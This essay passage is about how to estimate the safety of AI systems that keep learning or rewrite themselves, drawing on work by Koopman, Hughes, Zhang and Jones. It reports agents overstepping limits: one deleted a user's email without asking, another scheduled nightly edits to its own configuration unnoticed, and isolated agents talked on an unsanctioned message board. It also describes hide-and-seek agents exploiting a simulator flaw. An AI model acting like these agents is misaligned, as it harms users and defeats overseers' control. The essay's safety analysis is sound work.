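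The first car keeps meeting the same surprises, so fixing them removes nearly all of the danger. The second car's surprises are nearly all different, so 995 repairs make it only 1% better. Halving its rate of surprises would take about 69 billion miles, or more than 300 years at Waymo's present pace. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that if real surprises have such a "heavy tail", developers may never reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing each failure.

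A developer can check its own logs to see which car it has. In the second case, Good and Turing's method would divide the 990 types seen only once by a billion miles and correctly estimate one new type every 1.01 million miles. In the first case, the estimated rate would be close to zero. The developer would learn from this whether more driving of the same kind was worth paying for.

The second example also assumes that each repair removes only one type of surprise. Koopman's team tested a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones. Training on such scenes might remove many types of surprise at once, including raincoats and work vests. If each of the 995 repairs removed 50 types, with no overlap, the rate of surprises would fall by half. But Koopman warns that retraining sometimes fails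 to fix even the case it was meant for, and cites Waymo's trouble with school buses.

Koopman now thinks that companies can't catch every edge case and should ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Robotaxi companies reduce that risk by having cars request help from remote assistants. This works only if the car detects when it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

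### A formal definition of endless novelty

The surprises Koopman describes all exist from the start, so a fleet that drove for long enough would encounter them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) likewise assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution when it states the guarantees for Good and Turing's method. But a system that keeps learning can add types of behavior that didn't exist when testing began.

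Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, defined such a system from the point of view of someone watching it. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be designs, proofs or ways of playing a game. After seeing t of them, the observer has a model for predicting later ones, and ℓ(t, T) is that model's error on artifact T. With E standing for the average over chance, the system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

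- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An observer who stops learning will therefore always meet something harder to predict later, while one who keeps watching will predict better. A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns that it is random and nothing more surprising follows. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it fails the learnability condition, because earlier channels don't help predict the next.

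By this definition, a language model trained on fixed data isn't open-ended for an observer who can model that data. Hughes and colleagues accept that retraining the model or giving it new context weakens this conclusion. Open-endedness can also be temporary. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, kept surprising observers for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

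An engineer who calculates a failure rate from a finished record is an observer whose model stopped at time t. If the system is open-ended, that model will keep going out of date, however much evidence there was before t, but it may not become worthless. For example, the error ℓ(t, T) = 1 − t/T meets both conditions. An observer who stops at artifact 1,000 has an error of 0.5 at artifact 2,000 and 0.9 at artifact 10,000, but the error never reaches 1. If the observer has always seen the first 90% of the sequence, the error stays at 0.1, so in this example a record stays useful if it grows in proportion to the sequence.

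New behavior also isn't necessarily dangerous. A reliability demonstration predicts only whether a system will fail, and that can stay predictable while much else changes. Hughes and colleagues count DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, as open-ended during its training because it kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier ones. All those strategies still consisted of legal moves.

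Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) add harm to the definition in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. R_t is the harm an observer expects from an artifact, given what the observer has seen by time t. Safety certification fails if R_t is within an agreed limit for one artifact but above it for a later one. They define this failure but don't prove that open-ended systems must fail this way. For a parallel definition about human values, they state that the failure doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

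The formula also leaves out the worst case, in which an artifact seems acceptable at time t and turns out not to be. It uses the observer's expectations at time t for both artifacts, so the observer already expects the later one to be too harmful and could refuse the certificate.

### Strategies that took hundreds of millions of games

An OpenAI experiment shows how late new behavior can appear. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored when no seeker could see them, and seekers scored when they could see a hider. The agents learned to use the objects even though they got no reward for touching them.

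| Episodes of training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get in |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box first |

The researchers had expected locking the ramps away to be the last step. About 270 million episodes later, seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves whether or not they were on the ground, so an agent that grabbed the box beneath it could move both. This had been possible since the first episode, but it didn't matter until the seekers learned to exploit it.

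If none of those 270 million episodes had included box surfing, the zero-failure bound would have put its rate at no more than one in 90 million episodes, just before agents began using it regularly. The bound would have been valid for a fixed set of agents, but training kept changing them. If the researchers had stopped training at 200 million episodes and tested those agents, the results would have stayed relevant for as long as the same agents played each other.

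Baker and colleagues think this game is unlikely to produce more strategies, so it probably stops producing new behavior too. They also describe the same sequence of strategies in three independent training runs, which suggests that a developer can sample a system that keeps learning by treating each whole run, from first episode to last, as one trial. Anyone who had watched one run to the end would have expected box surfing in the next.

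To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs lead to a particular harm, the developer would need about 300 complete runs without that harm. Each run would have to include as much learning as the period of use it represents and take place in a realistic copy of the system's surroundings. That is practical for a simulated game but much less so for an assistant that learns from millions of people.

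### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own program. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the logs from its own tests, proposes a feature and adds it to its code. If the resulting agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

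After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test based on real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The first agent's record was therefore a poor guide to later agents, but a conservative one, because the failure rate on SWE-bench fell from 80% to 50%. Progress was uneven, and in rounds 4 and 56 an ancestor of the best agent scored lower than its parent.

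The improvements also raised the SWE-bench score when Zhang and colleagues put a different language model into the redesigned program, by 10 points with OpenAI's o3-mini and by about 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A tester could have predicted the direction of the change from the original record, but not its size.

Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behavior, but their experiment limited what could change. They kept the language model fixed, ran the agents in isolated environments, and prevented the agents from editing the process that selected and tested them. Even if all 80 new agents were harmless and counted as independent trials, the chance that the next would be harmful could be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is larger than that because the agents inherited code from one another.

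Other systems relax some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works. Unless such an agent resets after every task, it could have as many versions as tasks, leaving at most one trial per version.

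An agent with a lasting memory can change in this way even if its weights never do. Sheth and colleagues describe two reports about OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents act on a user's behalf. One agent began deleting a user's email after the instruction to ask first dropped out of its overfull working memory. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the agent's configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behavior for two weeks.

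Agents can also influence one another. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, so testers can't assume that parallel runs are independent trials.

### Forecasting rare behavior from a small test

If a system and its users stay the same, a tester can estimate how likely a rare behavior is without waiting for it to happen. A language model can answer the same query in different ways, so a query may have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer even if no such answer appears in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for each query, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words or by sampling many answers.

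The forecast relies on the riskiest queries. Each query has some chance of producing a harmful answer, and Q(n) is the value of that chance that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold, and Jones and colleagues estimate that factor from the ten riskiest queries in the test. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries. The factor between them is two-thirds, and applying it repeatedly gives the other three rows.

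| How rare the query is | −ln Q(n) | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who took only one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing harmful. The zero-failure bound would then have allowed up to three harmful answers per 1,000 queries, and the tester would not have known that a few queries were far more dangerous than the rest.

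Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. For the single riskiest query, across a range of models and test sizes, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

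The average error for the riskiest query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so a large relative error could be a small absolute one, but small probabilities matter when a model answers billions of queries.

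The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study distribution shift, and they point out that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for a model. They checked forecasts only for sets of queries up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. The tester also has to name the harmful behavior in advance. The method is therefore good for forecasting rare events when the distribution stays the same, but it can't forecast a strategy that the system hasn't invented yet.

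Instead of sampling inputs, a tester can also search for ones that trigger harm. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can help by generating varied attacks. Engineers can fix the failures they find this way, but they still have to learn from ordinary use how often each would occur.

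### What it costs to hold a system still

Freezing a system before release is the most direct way to make its behavior stable enough to sample. The developer lets it explore in the laboratory, picks one version and freezes everything that could change what it does, including its weights, memory, tools and configuration files. The ordinary statistical formulas then apply. To show with 95% confidence that the version causes harm in fewer than one task in 10,000, a tester needs 30,000 tasks without harm.

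That is far more testing than self-modifying agents usually get. Zhang and colleagues ran even their most promising agents on only 200 SWE-bench tasks during the search. If none of those tasks had caused harm, the bound would have been 1.5%. Tests of the released version should also use new tasks, because an agent chosen for its high score on one set tends to do worse on another.

Once frozen, the released system stops learning from its users. It can still develop new behavior in the laboratory, but users get that behavior only when the developer releases a new version, and each version needs its own test or a well-founded belief that it is no worse than the last. The operational profile can also change after freezing, because people find new uses for a fixed model and its own outputs can return to it as unfamiliar inputs.

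If the developer wants the system to keep learning after release, another option is to limit its outputs. Koopman recommends pairing an untrusted "doer", which can be any learned system, with a simple and well-tested "checker". Engineers define a region of safe outputs, deliberately smaller than the true safe region to keep the rule simple, and the checker steps in when the doer's output falls outside it. One example is an 8.5-tonne autonomous vehicle with an enforced speed limit. If the limiter works, the vehicle can't exceed that speed, no matter what its driving software does.

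Output limits don't restore a stable distribution, because the doer can keep changing its behavior within those limits. But the tester no longer needs a stable distribution for the harms the limits rule out. The checker has to work for every output the doer could produce, so engineers need to verify it across the whole range, not just on the outputs it has already handled. They can do this for a vehicle's speed, but free text has no comparable range to test.

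Koopman's slides also show checkers for planning and control, but only question marks beside the learned software that recognizes objects. A checker can keep a car away from pedestrians only if the car has detected them. If engineers set a tighter limit, the checker will also block more new behavior that would have been safe and useful.

Sheth and colleagues argue that such tradeoffs are unavoidable because safety, speed and novelty form a trilemma, in which improving any two makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days while its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit of the registry found 512 vulnerabilities. This is evidence that security failed to keep up with growth in one case, but not that it had to. Limiting a system also sacrifices almost nothing when the system has no good use for what the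 limit rules out, as with a speed limit on a vehicle that never has a good reason to go faster.

Another proposal is to keep exploration within a small distance, ε, of behavior already known to be safe, and to limit how much each new artifact may differ from the last. Distance may be a poor measure of danger, since a small change in software can have a large effect. Even with a good measure, the result depends on whether the set of safe examples can grow. If it can't, the system stays in a fixed region that testers can gradually cover, and it eventually runs out of new behavior. If every behavior that passes is added to the set, 100 steps can take the system as far as 100ε from the behavior that testers first approved. The limit then controls only how fast the system moves away from the behavior already tested, and testers have to collect new evidence at least as fast.
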